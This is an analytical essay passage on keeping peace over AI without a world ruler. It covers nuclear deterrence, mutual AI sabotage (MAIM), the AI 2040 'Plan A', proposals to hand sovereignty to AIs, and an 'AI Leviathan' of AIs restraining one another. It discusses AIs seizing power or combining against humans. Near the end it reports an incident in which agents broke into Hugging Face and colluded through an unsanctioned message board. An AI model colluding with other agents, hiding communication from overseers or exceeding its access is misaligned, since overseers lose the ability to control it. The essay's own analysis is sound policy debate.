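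Negarchy offers a kind of enforcement that premise 3 omits. Parties can arrange matters so that nobody can act alone, instead of relying on a superior power to stop violators by force. The American example also shows the weakness of this idea, because the arrangement ended after about seventy years in a war that killed more than 600,000 people, after which the national government was much stronger. A veto is also easier to design for a missile than for research, since a researcher can make progress without anyone else's consent.

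### Eighty-one years without nuclear war

In 1946 a group of atomic scientists published *One World or None*, whose title summed up the federalists' forecast that the world would either unite under one government or be destroyed. There is still no world government, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although nine countries now have them.

The usual explanation is deterrence. Once both superpowers could retaliate after any first strike, *q* was close to zero. But deterrence cannot explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, or the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, against enemies that had none. Nina Tannenwald has argued that a taboo against using the weapons also developed, so that leaders came to see their use as wrong as well as risky.

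Treaties probably helped as well. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Most governments instead signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and let inspectors visit their nuclear plants. No superior power enforces the treaty. North Korea left it in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later, but few countries have followed.

Some of the peace may have been luck. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine that American ships were harassing reportedly wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signaled that five American missiles were on their way, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. These cases might show that safeguards and sensible people stop errors in time, but if ten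 such incidents had each had a 10% chance of ending in war, the world would have had only about a 35% chance of avoiding war in all of them.

The record cannot settle how large the danger was, because very different levels of risk would often have produced it.

| Risk of nuclear war each year | Chance of 81 years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 5% | 2% |

The peaceful years are strong evidence against an annual risk of 5%, but they do little to distinguish 0.1% from 1%, a difference that matters greatly over a century. The record would be weaker evidence if a nuclear war had been likely to kill everybody, because nobody would have been left to observe one. But most wars that the superpowers might have fought in the 1950s or 1960s would have left many survivors, so the record still counts as evidence.

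The federalists were therefore wrong that the world would soon be destroyed without a world state, though they may still have been right that a world of armed states cannot avoid destruction by luck forever.

Arms control has weakened since its best years. Countries cut the world's stock of nuclear warheads from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 in 2025, partly under treaties between Washington and Moscow. The last of these, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the treaty was suspended in 2023 over tensions around Ukraine and expired in 2026. That left no treaty limiting the two largest arsenals. Agreements without an enforcer can last for decades, but they can lapse once the parties stop wanting them.

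### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang apply deterrence to AI. They argue that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project if it sees that the rival is close to dominance through AI. Every state knows this, so none should expect to gain from a race. They call the result *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

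The threat would escalate from spying and cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to tell each other in advance what would provoke each step, to build data centres far from cities, and to let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Under this proposal, the danger that Katzke and Futerman saw in an American race becomes a reason not to start one.

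A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to punish it afterwards, while sabotage under MAIM is supposed to stop a dangerous AI before anyone can use it. To do so in time, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), countries must detect and respond to dangerous development faster than any one of them could secretly break out of the limits. If a breakout takes six weeks, a government whose spies need four weeks to notice it and whose leaders need three more to act will be a week too late. Better monitoring and better means of sabotage could close that gap.

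*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. It also doubts that deterrence could halt AI permanently, though mutual sabotage would slow both sides, whereas a race speeds both up. AI developed more slowly could still be misaligned, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that settling the conflict between states would not remove that danger.

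### AI 2040 and the destruction of compute

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most detailed plan so far for keeping the peace over AI without a common ruler. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends this plan, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict that it will happen. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence, which arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

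The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes to make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Openness is supposed to let governments see what others are doing and keep any company from gaining a dangerous lead. There would be no global regulator. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview with Kokotajlo.

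The checks start with advanced AI chips, which only a few companies can make and which are mostly in data centres that are hard to hide. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to sites that both sides can audit. The project estimates that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence with them. That estimate implies a time limit on the deal, which better chips and algorithms would shorten.

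Plan A relies on a threat that its designers call *mutually assured compute destruction*, which Mowshowitz describes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* as a version of MAIM. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending coded permission. If either side broke the deal, the other could destroy the violator's data centres without attacking its homeland or killing many people.

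The destruction matters because the deal allows computing power to keep growing. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes a runaway improvement in AI about five times faster. A runaway improvement that would have taken a year could therefore take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. A country that could win so quickly would have a high *q*, and so would every rival it feared.

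Forethought mainly doubts that a country would carry out its threat. Under nuclear deterrence, a state refrains from attacking because it expects retaliation, whereas Plan A requires a state to destroy its rival's data centres knowing that it will lose its own in return. Doing so might also weaken its position in the race that followed. In 2040, for example, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States, but only about a tenth as much if both fell back on the chips they had stored since before the deal.

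The sacrifice would extend beyond data centres, because the cheater could rebuild them. The victim would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild those factories, and by then the factories and robots might make up most of the economy. If a government counts human extinction as a loss of 100 and the loss of most of its economy as 40, it should carry out the threat only if doing so would cut the chance of extinction by more than 40 percentage points. A government that thought the danger was smaller would be tempted to race instead, and its rival could predict that.

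A third power makes matters worse. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres would have to be within China's reach and some within America's, so neither country could stop Europe on its own. Any two of the three might also agree to race together against the third.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), objects that the parties have no way to settle a dispute short of destruction. It quotes an episode from the scenario in which the two governments disagree about whether a new training method is safe, and their presidents "bargain and threaten" until China agrees to a ban. Nuclear powers can at least see a missile launch on radar, it adds, but nobody has an equally clear sign that AI has become dangerous. A government might therefore destroy its rival's computers by mistake, or because its own economy depended less on such computers.

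Hobbes would have recognised the critic's complaint that Plan A has no judge. One of the plan's defenders replied that open research and a mutual threat would still be a significant improvement on the present, even if countries had to handle disputes case by case. That is probably true, but it implies that Plan A would manage the state of nature between states without ending it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. On those figures, the world has about a 4–17% chance of adopting such a plan and avoiding catastrophe.

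### Whether Plan A ends with a ruler

The plan's supporters do not expect the balance between states to last forever. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that people would "hand over the sovereignty layer of government" to AIs once they are very certain the AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040. Presidents would still decide everyday policy, but if one attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear attack for no reason, the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse.

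Hobbes would have called those AIs sovereign, because they would have the final say over armed force. On Alexander's account, then, Plan A ends in handover after a decade of work on alignment. 80,000 Hours reports that the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody solved alignment, so the plan does not force a handover on a fixed date. In a discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its writers goes further, saying that people should mostly be handing decisions to the AIs by the epilogue, when superintelligence exists.

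Alexander's reason for the handover supports Hobbes more than the rest of the plan does. He fears that a deal between governments will break down, as arms control treaties have, and he wants aligned AIs in control before that happens. Forethought's proposal also supports Hobbes. To make the threat of destruction believable, it suggests programming reliable AIs to bomb data centres after a violation, without waiting for human approval. An enforcer that neither government could overrule would be a superior power in Hobbes's sense, even if it had only one job.

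The result might still not be a singleton. Alexander expects countries or companies to give their AIs different values, and the AIs to bargain with one another. Peace would then depend on many AIs restraining each other.

### A Leviathan of many AIs

Hendrycks had proposed such an arrangement three years earlier, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He feared that competition would favour selfish AIs, and suggested that cooperative AIs, with human help, could band together against any that tried to seize power. He called this group an AI Leviathan.

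Hendrycks took his model from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male dominates the group. Boehm argued that early humans prevented this by joining forces against bullies and by using weapons, which let the weak kill the strong. He called this a *reverse dominance hierarchy*. It starts from the same rough equality as Hobbes's state of nature, but people use their numbers to prevent a master from emerging instead of to create one. Despite its name, Hendrycks's Leviathan is therefore closer to Deudney's negarchy than to Hobbes's sovereign.

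Hendrycks admitted that having AIs contain one another works only while no single AI is stronger than all the others combined. Ten equally strong AIs could easily contain a rebel among them, but if one had 55% of the computing power, the other nine might fail even if they all cooperated. He thought power might well become that concentrated, as wealth often does.

The AIs could also combine against humans, which Hendrycks said would be catastrophic. He wanted humans and AIs to have a relationship like that of corals and the algae living inside them, which each supply something the other needs. But humans might have little to offer an advanced AI. Designers could make AIs artificially dependent on human well-being, though he expected competition to erode that dependence.

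A recent incident provides some evidence about how readily AIs collude. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. These agents were working for one company on similar tasks, so they may have had more reason to cooperate than AIs with different owners and aims. Still, the case shows that keeping AIs separate can be harder than their developers think, and an AI Leviathan would require AIs to communicate.

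### Mowshowitz's challenge

In December 2026 Mowshowitz called the alternatives to handover either worse or "severely unstable", with the one exception of not building superintelligence.

Mowshowitz discusses an alternative from Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI who wants humans to stay in charge by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks the world is not on course to succeed, and Mowshowitz points out that the proposal would need a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce. MAIM and Plan A have the same problem because they also require somebody to decide how much progress is too much.

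Mowshowitz has good grounds for calling these arrangements unstable, but he is judging the proposals he knows and has not proved that nobody can find a better one. His exception is an agreement to prevent everyone from building superintelligence. Such a ban would be easier to check than a gradual advance, particularly if it stopped computing power from growing. But governments would still have to count chips, inspect data centres and threaten those who cheated, so the agreement could break down for the same reasons as Plan A.

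Instability also matters less if people need the agreement for only a limited time. An agreement with a 2% chance of collapse each year would have about a 67% chance of lasting twenty years, but only a 13% chance of lasting a century. Twenty years might be enough for researchers to learn how to check a machine's aims, or for governments to find a better arrangement. Anyone who handed power to a single ruler now, to avoid relying on an unstable agreement, would have to trust that ruler before either of these things had happened.
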